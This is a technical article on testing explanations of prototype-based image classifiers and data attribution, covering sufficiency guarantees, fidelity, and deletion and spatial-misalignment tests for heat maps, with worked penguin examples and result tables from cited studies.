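*dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, describes a different kind of metric, which removes training cases, retrains the model and treats the resulting change in output as the gold standard for a training case's influence. The LDS is one such metric, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it averages over newly trained models and so cannot evaluate an explanation of one specific trained model. In their results with GPT-2, a language model, importance scores from a copy that had not yet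 trained on the target text reached an LDS of 0.1821, against 0.1613 for scores from the fine-tuned copy. A good LDS therefore does not show that the scores depend on what the model in use has learned, so an evaluator also needs a randomisation test.

Retraining can also undervalue near-duplicate training examples, because removing either one may change nothing even if removing both would change the prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole sets of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. This method favours varied sets, which suits a display with room for only a few neighbours. Size is also less of an obstacle now that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, have released an open-source library whose attribution methods scale to very large language models and their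 pre-training datasets.

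## Testing whether the examples shown are enough for the decision

The simplest check on an example is whether the model puts it in the same class as the input. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which this holds, and Monke and colleagues use it as the correctness score in ProtoScore. Their toolkit is for models whose prototypes stand for whole inputs, such as a complete heartbeat recording, and whose decoder turns latent vectors back into inputs. The program matches each input with its nearest prototype, decodes the prototype and classifies the result as if it were a new recording. The score is

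CR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = y_pᵢ],

where N is the number of inputs, yᵢ is the class the model predicts for input i, and y_pᵢ is the class it predicts for the decoded prototype. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so 88 matches in 100 recordings give a fidelity of 0.88.

In many of these models, the predicted class is the class of the nearest prototype, so the two labels agree by construction. Monke and colleagues note that fidelity in built-in prototype models depends only on how well the encoder and decoder reconstruct an input. A fidelity score of 0.88 would mean that decoding distorted some prototypes enough to change their class. Users need to know this because they see the decoded prototype, but it has little to do with why the model chose the class.

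Poor examples can still get a perfect fidelity score. On ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings labelled normal or abnormal, three of the five models trained with one prototype method had a fidelity of 1.00, including the model with the highest validation loss. The same three models scored 0.00 on whether their prototypes represent the data, because no prototype was close enough to the centre of any cluster of recordings. As with the identical class test for neighbours, a stock example of the predicted class is enough for a perfect score.

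Fidelity also compares one input with one example at a time, so it doesn't show whether other inputs with different predictions would have received the same explanation.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits it receives the same prediction. To test this, an evaluator must turn the displayed pictures and numbers into a condition that an input either meets or fails. For ProtoPNet's top-k explanations, Soria and colleagues count an image as fitting if the k prototypes shown have exactly the activations shown and no other prototype has an activation above the lowest of them.

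In their penguin network, the royal penguin image has activations of 1 for the emperor beak, 3 for the emperor neck patch, 1 for the belly, 8 for the royal beak and 2 for the royal crests. Royal wins by 115 points to 47.

Another image has activations [6, 7, 1, 8, 2]. The royal class still gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 points, because the emperor's beak and neck patch have no weight for that class. The emperor class gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 points, so the network predicts "emperor penguin".

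The top-1 explanation for both images is a royal beak with an activation of 8. A user who saw only this explanation could not tell which species the network had predicted, and for the emperor image it would seem to support the wrong species.

Fidelity does not detect the problem. A part-prototype network has no decoder, but an evaluator could have the network classify the training photograph that the royal beak came from. If the network labels that photograph a royal penguin, the explanation scores 1 for the royal image and 0 for the emperor image, even though the royal beak is no more sufficient in one case than in the other.

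### Testing the worst case for each rival

Soria and colleagues call an explanation that guarantees the prediction an abductive latent explanation. It is "abductive" because its conditions are enough to produce the prediction, and "latent" because those conditions concern similarities to prototypes in latent space rather than pixels.

Their simplest algorithm starts the explanation with the most activated prototype. This fixes that prototype's activation, and every other activation can be anywhere from 0 up to that value. For each rival class, the algorithm then constructs the case within these limits that is least favourable to the predicted class. It gives each prototype outside the explanation the highest permitted activation if that prototype has at least as much weight for the rival as for the predicted class, and the lowest otherwise. If the predicted class still scores at least as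 high as the rival, the algorithm rules that rival out. It then adds the next most activated prototype, which lowers the limit for the remaining ones, and repeats the test until no rivals remain.

The program needs to check only one case per rival class, because the difference between two class scores is a weighted sum of activations, and such a sum is largest when every activation is at one end of its range. For the bird network, that is at most 199 comparisons each time the program adds a prototype. Guarantees about pixels take far more computation, because a solver has to analyse the whole encoder.

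The table applies the algorithm to the two penguin images, with the same weights as before.

| Image | Prototypes shown | Limit for the others | Worst case: predicted class | Worst case: rival | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal | Royal beak (8) | 8 | 120 | 216 | No |
| Royal | Previous, plus neck patch (3) | 3 | 95 | 81 | Yes |
| Emperor | Royal beak (8) | 8 | 0 | 200 | No |
| Emperor | Previous, plus neck patch (7) | 7 | 70 | 185 | No |
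| Emperor | Previous, plus emperor beak (6) | 6 | 130 | 170 | No |
| Emperor | Previous, plus royal crests (2) | 2 | 130 | 110 | Yes |

Two prototypes are enough for the decision on the royal image, and one of them is evidence for the other species. The neck patch belongs in the explanation because its low activation shows that nothing else in the image has an activation above 3. The explanation doesn't need the yellow crests, even though they contribute 30 points to the royal score.

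A developer who picked the two largest contributions to the royal score would instead show the royal beak and the crests. Those two are not sufficient, because emperor can still win by 216 points to 150 if the other three activations can be as high as 8. A list of the best evidence for the winning class can therefore be accurate and persuasive without guaranteeing the prediction.

The emperor image needs four of its five prototypes shown because its winning margin is only 22 points, compared with 68 for the royal image. With a smaller margin, the unseen prototypes could more easily reverse the result.

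### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and recorded how many prototypes the algorithm needed. The table gives the averages.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
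| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

ProtoPNet usually displays ten prototypes, and only the digits need fewer on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading for the networks they trained. That is probably right for the birds, but an average cannot establish it for every dataset. Correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, which could mean that 90 cars in 100 need five and the other ten need 78, so the usual display would be enough for most cars. The share of images for which ten prototypes are enough would be more useful than the average.

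A guaranteed explanation for a bird image is also too long for anyone to read. Soria and colleagues take this as evidence that current prototype networks need many components to justify a decision, not as a defect of their method. This qualifies the claim that such networks are interpretable.

On every dataset with wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones, from 1.1 times as long on CIFAR-100 to 11 times as long on the cars. The researchers suggest using explanation size as a sign of model uncertainty. The penguin images suggest that wrong predictions need longer explanations because their highest class scores are often close, which leaves more room for unseen prototypes to change the outcome. If so, the gap between the two highest class scores might be just as good a warning, and it takes one subtraction to compute. An evaluator who wants to use explanation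 size as a warning should compare it with this gap.

### The same test on other architectures

Because the algorithm needs only activations and the weights of a linear last layer, it works for other prototype networks too. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five designs: ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, TesNet, a version of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are Gaussian distributions, and PIP-Net, which has no separate prototype vectors and treats each dimension of its latent space as a prototype. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed.

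| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | Not trained | Not trained |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | About 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

On the birds, PIP-Net needs about a seventeenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, with accuracies of 82.7% and 83.9%. But the ranking doesn't carry over to other datasets. PIP-Net needs the most prototypes on the pets, and TesNet goes from the most on the flowers to the fewest on the pets. (The figure of 16 for TesNet comes from its reported share of 4.4% of the prototypes.)

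The number of prototypes needed also varies widely between images. PIP-Net's average of 18 on the birds has a standard deviation of 38, and TesNet's average of 58 has one of 156. Since an explanation can't have fewer than one prototype, most images must need only a few while a small number need very many.

Retraining also affects the average. The two papers report averages of 239 and 314 for ProtoPNet on the birds, although its accuracy was about 84% in both. For the flowers, the average fell from 288 to 199 while accuracy rose from 72% to 82.8%. A difference of that size between two designs, each trained once, is weak evidence that one is more interpretable.

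The way the program builds the explanation can matter even more. PIP-Net has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero. Soria and colleagues therefore tried starting with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. They then added whichever prototype did most to limit the strongest rival class's score. This reduced the average on the pets from 131 to 30, but on the birds it raised the share of prototypes needed from 2.3% to 28.1%. This method assumes that every unseen prototype could reach the maximum activation of 1, whereas the top-k method lowers that limit with each prototype it adds.

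### Prototypes that are active and prototypes that matter

Counting the prototypes that respond to an image is a cruder measure of how much an explanation omits. In QuanProto, Schlinge and colleagues divide each prototype's activation by the highest activation for that image and count the results above 0.1. They call this count the local size. The averages for the bird images were as follows.

| Network | Prototypes in use | Local size |
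|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 68 |

QuanProto calculates its prototype-quality metrics using only the five most activated prototypes for each image. Schlinge and colleagues chose five because users normally see only a few. For ProtoPNet on the bird images, this leaves out more than 99% of the prototypes that count as active. Good scores therefore apply only to the prototypes shown to users, and the rest of the calculation could be quite different.

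But local size overstates how many prototypes a decision needs, because it counts every prototype whose activation is above a tenth of the highest. In ProtoPNet, an activation of 4 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.019. If that is the highest activation, any prototype above 0.4 counts as active, which allows squared distances of up to about 2, more than 100 times as large. In the royal penguin image, the highest activation is 8 and the lowest is 1, so all five prototypes count as active, but two are enough to guarantee the decision.

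Activity also doesn't account for the weights in the last layer. In Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet for birds, 99.3% of these weights are zero or close to it. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, that leaves about 2,800 larger weights, or 14 per species, so most of the 1,348 active prototypes add almost nothing to the score of any one species. About 28 activations would account for nearly all of the difference between two species, although a guarantee must also cover the other 198 species.

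Local size, like explanation size, depends on the design. PIP-Net's local size stays between 68 and 71 on all four datasets in the study, perhaps because its training encourages each of the 49 image patches to match a single prototype. ProtoPNet's local size falls to 16 on a dataset with ten kinds of animal, where the network has only 50 prototypes. PIP-Net has by far the smallest local size on the bird dataset and the largest on the animal dataset.

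### Combinations that no photograph produces

The worst case for a top-1 explanation of the royal penguin has activations of 8 for the royal beak, the emperor beak, the neck patch and the belly, and 0 for the crests. A photograph of one bird is unlikely to produce this combination, but the algorithm includes it because it considers every set of activations within the limits, whether or not an image could produce it.

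This makes the test one-sided. If an explanation passes, no image that fits it can receive a different prediction, but a failure shows only that some combination of activations would change the prediction. The emperor image in the penguin example is itself a list of activations that Soria and colleagues made up for a toy network. The average of 239 prototypes for a bird is the number needed, taken in this order of activation, to rule out every such combination, and fewer might be enough for all real photographs. To show that an explanation misleads in practice, an evaluator would have to find a real image that fits it but receives a different prediction.

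The distances between prototypes can rule out some of the impossible combinations of activations. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and prototypes A and B are 5 apart. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 4 and 6 from B, so its ProtoPNet similarity to B is between 0.03 and 0.06. Without this constraint, if A were the least activated prototype shown, a top-k explanation would allow B any activation up to A's, which is 0.69.

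Distances to two prototypes narrow the possibilities further, because the patch must be where two spheres meet. For spheres of radius r₁ and r₂ whose centres are d apart, Soria and colleagues enclose the intersection in a sphere of radius

r₃ = (2/d) √(s(s − d)(s − r₁)(s − r₂)), with s = (d + r₁ + r₂)/2.

With radii of 3 and 4 and centres 5 apart, r₃ is 2.4, smaller than either original radius. The program adds one distance at a time until it can guarantee the prediction, then removes any distance that is unnecessary.

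In the CIFAR-10 network, which has a single patch per image, the triangle inequality reduces the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7. Most networks have more patches per image, and the program must limit the similarity for every one of them. Explaining a correctly classified bird image then takes an average of 671 distances between patches and prototypes. For the wrongly classified birds in the sample, the explanation included all 98,000 distances that the network computes.

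The argument is simpler for PIP-Net because each patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1. If two prototypes have similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 to a patch, the similarities of all the others add up to 0.1.

These refinements can be slow. In the 2026 comparison by Soria and colleagues, the top-k method took about a second per bird photograph for ProtoPNet, while the method with spheres averaged 41 minutes. The geometric methods for TesNet and the Gaussian network exceeded the time limit on the bird photographs.

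### Exact numbers and spare prototypes

The guarantee requires exact activations, which is a problem in practice. Hardly any other photograph will have an activation of exactly 3.954 for the same prototype, so the explanation for every photograph in a test set could be sufficient simply because each explanation fits only one photograph. But people take the royal beak's score of 8 to mean a strong match, and would expect the explanation to hold for a similar bird with a score of 7.8.

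An evaluator can allow for this by giving the shown activations a tolerance t and repeating the worst-case test. For the top-2 explanation of the royal penguin, the royal beak could then be as low as 8 − t, and the neck patch and any unseen prototype as high as 3 + t. The worst case is 95 − 5t points for royal and 81 + 27t for emperor. Royal still wins at t = 0.4, by 93 to 91.8, but loses at t = 0.5. Rounding the activations to whole numbers would therefore break the guarantee, since it can change them by up to 0.5. Evaluators could report the largest safe tolerance, here just under 0.44, so that users know how much error in the displayed activations the guarantee allows.

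The number of prototypes in a guaranteed explanation also depends partly on arbitrary choices in how the developer built the network. If a developer stores every penguin prototype twice and halves all the weights, the network classifies every image exactly as before. But the guaranteed explanation for the royal penguin grows from two prototypes to three, because the copy of the royal beak comes before the neck patch in the list.

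Soria and colleagues acknowledge that removing or merging prototypes would reduce explanation sizes, and they recommend dividing the size by the largest size possible. This relative size can also mislead. In the penguin network, adding duplicates lowers it from 2 in 5 to 3 in 10, so the longer explanation looks more compact. Adding prototypes that never activate would lower it further without shortening any explanation. It is safer to report both the absolute and relative sizes, along with the total number of prototypes and the number left after removing duplicates and prototypes with no weight.

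### Sufficient features for nearest neighbours

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, sufficiency is harder to test when the explanation consists of features instead of neighbours, as in the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues study.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and a stored case for each of the eight combinations. It can represent a lender who approves applicants with a clean repayment record and either a job or savings. With k = 1, the classifier refuses a loan to an applicant who has none of the three. The lack of a clean repayment record is sufficient for the refusal, since neither a job nor savings can make up for it. The lack of a job and the lack of savings are also sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. Both sets of features are minimal, which means that removing any feature would make them insufficient. Only the set containing just the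 repayment record is a minimum set, the smallest possible.

A minimal set is easy to find if there is a fast way to check whether a given set is sufficient. The program starts with all the features and tries removing each one in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. The result can depend on the order in which it tries the features. In the example, a program that tries removing the repayment record first will succeed and end up with the longer explanation.

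Finding a minimum sufficient set of features is NP-hard for every odd k, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all datasets unless P = NP. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues prove this from a known hard problem, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. They turn each point into a feature and each link into a stored case of the opposite class, so that a set of features is sufficient exactly when it touches every link. The result holds for Hamming distance, which counts the yes-or-no features that differ, and for all the common distances on numerical features. These include Euclidean distance, even though finding the closest input of another class is tractable under that distance.

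Checking whether a particular set is sufficient depends more on the distance measure.

| Distance | k = 1 | k = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for any fixed k |
| Manhattan | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Hamming | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

A coNP-complete problem also has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface, so the program can use linear programming to search for a counterexample to the explanation. The number of regions to search can be as high as the number of stored cases to the power 2k. That limit is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 cases and k = 3, so a polynomial-time search can still be slow.

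For Manhattan distance with k = 1, the check is short enough to do by hand. It copies the values of each stored case of the opposite class, one case at a time, into the features that the explanation leaves free. If none of the resulting inputs changes class, the features that the explanation fixes are sufficient.

Two of the lender's four cases from the earlier example were refusals, Q at (1, 3) and R at (5, 1). With k = 1, the lender approves the application at (1, 1) because its nearest case is P at (2, 1). To test whether the second feature is sufficient alone, the program keeps the application's second feature at 1 and copies the first feature from Q and then from R. Copying from Q gives (1, 1), which is still approved, but copying from R gives (5, 1), which is refused because it is identical to R. The first feature alone also fails, because copying the second feature from Q gives (1,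 3), which is refused, so the only sufficient set contains both features.

These explanations can still be practical to compute. In experiments with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to compute them in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, even for the NP-hard problems.

A guarantee about activations covers combinations that the encoder may never produce. A guarantee about features covers actual inputs to the classifier, but it can still include inputs that never occur. If the lender's first feature can only be between 0 and 2, the application at (5, 1) is impossible, and every possible application with a second feature of 1 is nearest to P, so the second feature alone is sufficient. An evaluator should therefore report the permitted range of each feature along with the size of the explanation.

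## Testing whether the highlighted image region is what matched

Even when a set of prototypes guarantees a prediction, the highlighted regions can mislead the user about where in the photograph the matches were. The activations are exact, but a separate step draws the box or heat map and can select the wrong pixels.

### How an exact score gets the wrong box

A patch vector depends on a much larger area of the image than the usual drawing method shows. In a network with a 7 by 7 grid, that method treats each vector as a summary of one 32 by 32 pixel square in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. But a convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 filter calculates each output from one position and its eight neighbours, so an output depends on a 5 by 5 area after two such layers and a 21 by 21 area after ten. Layers that shrink the grid widen the area further. The part of the image that can affect a vector,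 called its receptive field, may be the entire image in a deep network, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) note in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

ProtoPNet makes its heat map by stretching the grid of 49 similarities over the photograph (upsampling). Any encoder that produced the same similarities would get the same heat map, whichever pixels it had used. The heat map shows all 49 similarities, but only the highest sets the activation, so a second bright area may have had no effect on it. The box always surrounds the brightest 5% of the heat map's pixels, about 2,500, whether the match depended on a bird's eye or on the whole bird.

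ProtoTree, a network that uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree, sets every similarity except the highest to zero before upsampling. This removes the irrelevant bright areas, but it still places the match over a single grid position. In one of Xu-Darme and colleagues' examples, ProtoTree seems from the display to be comparing two tree branches, but it was also using the bird.

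### Tracing the activation back to the pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proposed an alternative, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces the activation back through the encoder to the pixels. PRP first assigns the whole activation to the grid position with the highest similarity. It then divides that amount among the numbers in the patch vector in proportion to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between each number and the corresponding number in the prototype, and ε is a small constant. Numbers closer to the prototype's therefore get larger shares.

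Suppose the vector has only three numbers, with squared differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The total squared distance is 0.5, which gives an activation of 1.10. The inverses are about 10, 5 and 5, so the three numbers receive 0.55, 0.27 and 0.27.

From there, each unit in the encoder passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If the unit with 0.55 had received contributions of 3, 1 and −2, it would pass back 0.41, 0.14 and 0. PRP repeats this for each layer, with a slightly different rule at the pixels. Because PRP ignores negative contributions, the heat map shows what raised the similarity but not what lowered it.

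PRP can highlight several separate areas for one match, which upsampling from a single grid position cannot do. But PRP is a post-hoc method, so it needs testing as much as upsampling does.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test removes the pixels that a heat map marks as most important and measures how far the similarity falls. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' version, the program records the prototype's activation and the grid position it came from, then ranks the pixels by the heat map. It blackens the top 0.1% of pixels, runs the encoder again and divides the new similarity at that position by the original. It continues in steps of 0.1% until it has blackened 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels.

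If the similarity falls from 4.0 to 1.0, the ratio is 0.25. The score is the average ratio over all the steps, so lower is better, and a score of 1 means deleting the pixels made no difference. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) also published a shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, which adds a random heat map as a baseline. The ratio is inverted in the shorter version's formula, but its text and results follow the definition above. The table gives the average scores for test images. SmoothGrads, another method that traces the similarity back to the pixels, averages the similarity's gradients over ten noisy copies of the image.

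| Network and encoder | Images | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Birds, cropped | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Birds, cropped | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

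PRP does better than upsampling in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, upsampling is hardly better than a random heat map. The differences are smaller for the cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills most of the picture and even an imprecise heat map lands on it. Results also vary between images. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 on birds, the standard deviation is 0.28 for both methods, so PRP may still do worse than upsampling on a particular photograph.

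The match may depend on more than 2% of the image, so a score of 0.61 doesn't necessarily mean that PRP chose the wrong pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the test to 10% of the pixels, using the training images that the prototypes came from. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the average ratio fell below 0.2 before 2% of the pixels were removed. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, it fell below 0.2 after about 7% were removed. They conclude that matches in these last two networks depend on larger areas of the image.

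The similarity formula could also explain part of the difference. On its own source image, a prototype starts at a distance of zero. A squared distance of 0.01 halves ProtoPNet's similarity but lowers ProtoTree's, which is calculated as e to the power −d², only from 1 to 0.99. The ratio reaches 0.2 at a squared distance of 0.19 in ProtoPNet and 1.61 in ProtoTree. The formula cannot explain the gap between the two ProtoPNets, which share it. Even so, deletion scores are safer for comparing heat maps of one network than for comparing networks.

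### Prototypes that only seemed to show the background

Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted how often the highlighted pixels missed the bird, using outlines supplied with the dataset. They classed a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

| Network and encoder | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
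| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

About half of ProtoTree's matches on test images seem to be in the background when upsampling is used to locate them, but almost none are when PRP is used. A developer who trusted the upsampled pictures might have tried to correct a bias that the network hardly had. Some of the background prototypes that researchers reported in early networks may have been visualization errors of this kind.

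However, overlap with the bird measures only how plausible the highlighted region is, so a program that outlined the bird and ignored the network would get a perfect result. PRP's 0.5% is persuasive because PRP also did best on the deletion test for the same network. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, PRP still places a sixth of the matches in the background, and these matches are more likely to reflect a real bias.

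### What deletion does besides removing evidence

Deleting pixels may lower the similarity even if those pixels did not matter, because the encoder was not trained on photographs with blacked-out areas. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted no more than 2% of the image to limit this problem, and their random baseline gives an idea of its size. When they tested ProtoPNet's car prototypes on the images the prototypes came from, random deletion gave a score of 0.60, compared with 0.46 for upsampling and 0.31 for PRP. Without the baseline, 0.46 would look like good evidence that upsampling had found the right pixels.

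Nauta and Seifert warn that the shape of a mask can also reveal the class. If a heat map traces a heron's neck and beak exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a black shape that still looks like a heron. The similarity may then stay high, giving a correct heat map a poor score. Deleting square blocks should reduce this effect, but they also remove pixels that the heat map did not select.

Repeated parts, such as a car's four tyres, can distort the result when the test tracks the prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, because another tyre may still match after the highlighted one is removed. Xu-Darme and colleagues avoid this by measuring similarity only at the original grid position, which tests whether the highlighted pixels produced that match. To test whether the decision depends on tyres, the evaluator has to remove all of them and track the class score.

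### Adding pixels and planting a yellow square

An addition test works in the opposite direction. Gautam and colleagues start with an image of random noise and copy in a photograph's pixels, beginning with those the heat map ranks highest. After each step they record the prototype's similarity, which should rise early if the heat map is right. They ran the test on 50 photographs of stop signs and averaged the results over ten prototypes. Both the similarity and the score for the stop sign class rose faster with PRP's ranking than with upsampling's. They published the results as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

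Two of the ten prototypes already had a high similarity to the noise. No heat map can be informative for such a prototype, because it activates regardless of what is in the photograph. An average over all prototypes would hide this, so evaluators should check each prototype's starting similarity.

The same researchers also trained ProtoPNet to recognise five groups of traffic signs, deliberately adding a cue by putting a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training data. In the test data, the network recognised 100% of stop signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one, so it was clearly relying mainly on the square.

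The upsampled heat maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes, numbers 6 and 8, responded to part of the square. Removing both reduced accuracy on the marked signs to 21.6%, which was consistent with the heat maps, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 88.8%. That layer can only reweight the remaining prototypes, so the other eight must also have carried information about the square.

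In a second network, half the stop signs in the training data had the square. Upsampling identified prototypes 4 and 9 as responding to it, but removing them left accuracy on marked signs at 100%. The PRP heat maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some weakly, which fits the network's behaviour much better.

A third experiment imitated an attack on the training data. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network then classified only 1.0% of marked stop signs correctly. Upsampling suggested that a single speed-limit prototype was responsible, but removing it raised accuracy on these signs only to 6.5%, and retraining the last layer lowered it to 2.5%. PRP showed that the square affected almost all of the speed-limit prototypes.

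These experiments are stronger evidence than the curves because they check the heat maps against the results of acting on them. But they do not establish that PRP marks the exact pixels that matter, since a heat map could cover some of the surrounding sign and still identify the right prototypes.

### Changing everything outside the box

Highlighting a box in a photograph implies that the pixels inside it produced the match, so changing the rest of the photograph should make no difference. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They take the most activated prototype and draw the smallest rectangle around all pixels above the 90th percentile of its upsampled heat map. A search program then alters only the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps that are each chosen to lower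 the prototype's activation.

The evaluator runs the network on the altered image and measures three changes. The location change is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one box covers. The activation change is the fall in the tested prototype's activation, divided by its original activation. The rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from classes other than the photograph's own that have a higher activation than the tested prototype. All three should be zero. The table gives the averages for bird photographs, with three training runs per network.

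| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

None of the networks passes. ProtoPNet loses almost a quarter of its activation even though no pixel in the box has changed. ProtoTree's activation changes much less, but its rank falls nearly as far, and ProtoTree loses the most accuracy.

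The similarity formulas help explain this pattern. If the squared distance between a patch vector and a prototype grows from 0.02 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's similarity falls by 17% and ProtoTree's by 2%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet also owes its good results to its similarity function, because removing the special terms from its training objective made little difference. Rank change is less sensitive to the formula because it depends only on the order of the activations.

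Because the search looks for the most damaging changes, a failure shows that pixels outside the box can affect the activation, but not how much they contributed to the match in the original photograph. Neural networks are often sensitive to changes designed to mislead them, so it would help to run the same search on an equal number of pixels inside the box. If the activation fell no further than it did in the search outside the box, there would be little reason to think the box marks the important region.

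Sacha and colleagues also tried to train networks whose boxes would pass the test. The network processed each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and a penalty discouraged differences between the two grids of similarities. They also randomly masked parts of the training images. For ProtoPNet, the activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and the location change from 24.0% to 8.5%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed almost the same. ProtoPool hardly improved, and its location change was still 30.0%.

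The penalty is very close to what the benchmark measures, so some improvement is unsurprising. A deletion test on the retrained networks would be a more independent check.

### The same test with mild noise

QuanProto, the library from Schlinge and colleagues, includes a gentler version of this test under the heading of output-completeness. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box, and it tests the five most activated prototypes instead of one. It draws the boxes from PRP heat maps, using the 95th percentile. (Noise applied to the whole image measures stability instead.)

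Let b and b′ be the boxes before and after the change, and s and s′ the activations. The visualisation location change (VLC) and prototype similarity change (PSC) are

VLC = 1 − |b ∩ b′| / |b ∪ b′| and PSC = |s − s′| / s.

The fraction in the first formula is the intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 80 by 80 pixels moves 20 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 4,800 pixels and cover 8,000, so the fraction is 0.60 and VLC is 0.40. If the activation falls from 4.0 to 3.4, PSC is 0.15. A rise to 4.6 would also give 0.15, because PSC doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

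Sacha and colleagues call these two measures PLC and PAC. QuanProto uses the same abbreviations for two other measures, the distance that the highest similarity moves on the grid and the overall change in the grid's similarities, so readers who compare results need to check which measures the abbreviations refer to.

A very large box can pass either version of the test. A box of 200 by 200 pixels leaves only a fifth of the photograph to alter. If it moves by 20 pixels, VLC is 0.18, less than half the value for the smaller box. A box around the entire photograph would score zero on both measures without showing the user which part matched. Oversized boxes can occur by accident, since two small bright areas in opposite corners produce a rectangle that covers nearly everything between them. Evaluators should therefore report the average box area with the scores.

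Schlinge and colleagues ran the test only on birds, because PRP takes a lot of computation. They describe the results as mixed. The boxes were most reliable for PIP-Net, less so for ProtoPNet, whose highest similarity moved around the grid more, and least reliable for ProtoPool. They conclude that PRP works better when a network's internal features are clearly separated. They published these results as a chart with rescaled axes, so readers can see how the networks rank but not how far any of them is from passing.

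Another possible explanation for PIP-Net's lead is its training, which rewards the network for matching the same prototype in two altered views of an image. This should make the network less sensitive to mild noise anywhere, so even a badly placed box would get a good score. Adding the same noise inside the box would help to separate the two explanations, because if the box is correct, noise inside it should affect the match more than noise outside it.

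### Birds with known parts

All these tests are harder on photographs, because deleting pixels damages the image and nobody has marked exactly where each part is. The usual bird dataset marks each part with a single point, and evaluators draw a box of fixed size around it. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, avoids both problems. Its tests remove whole parts rather than pixels, and it supplies an exact outline for each beak, eye, foot, tail and wing.

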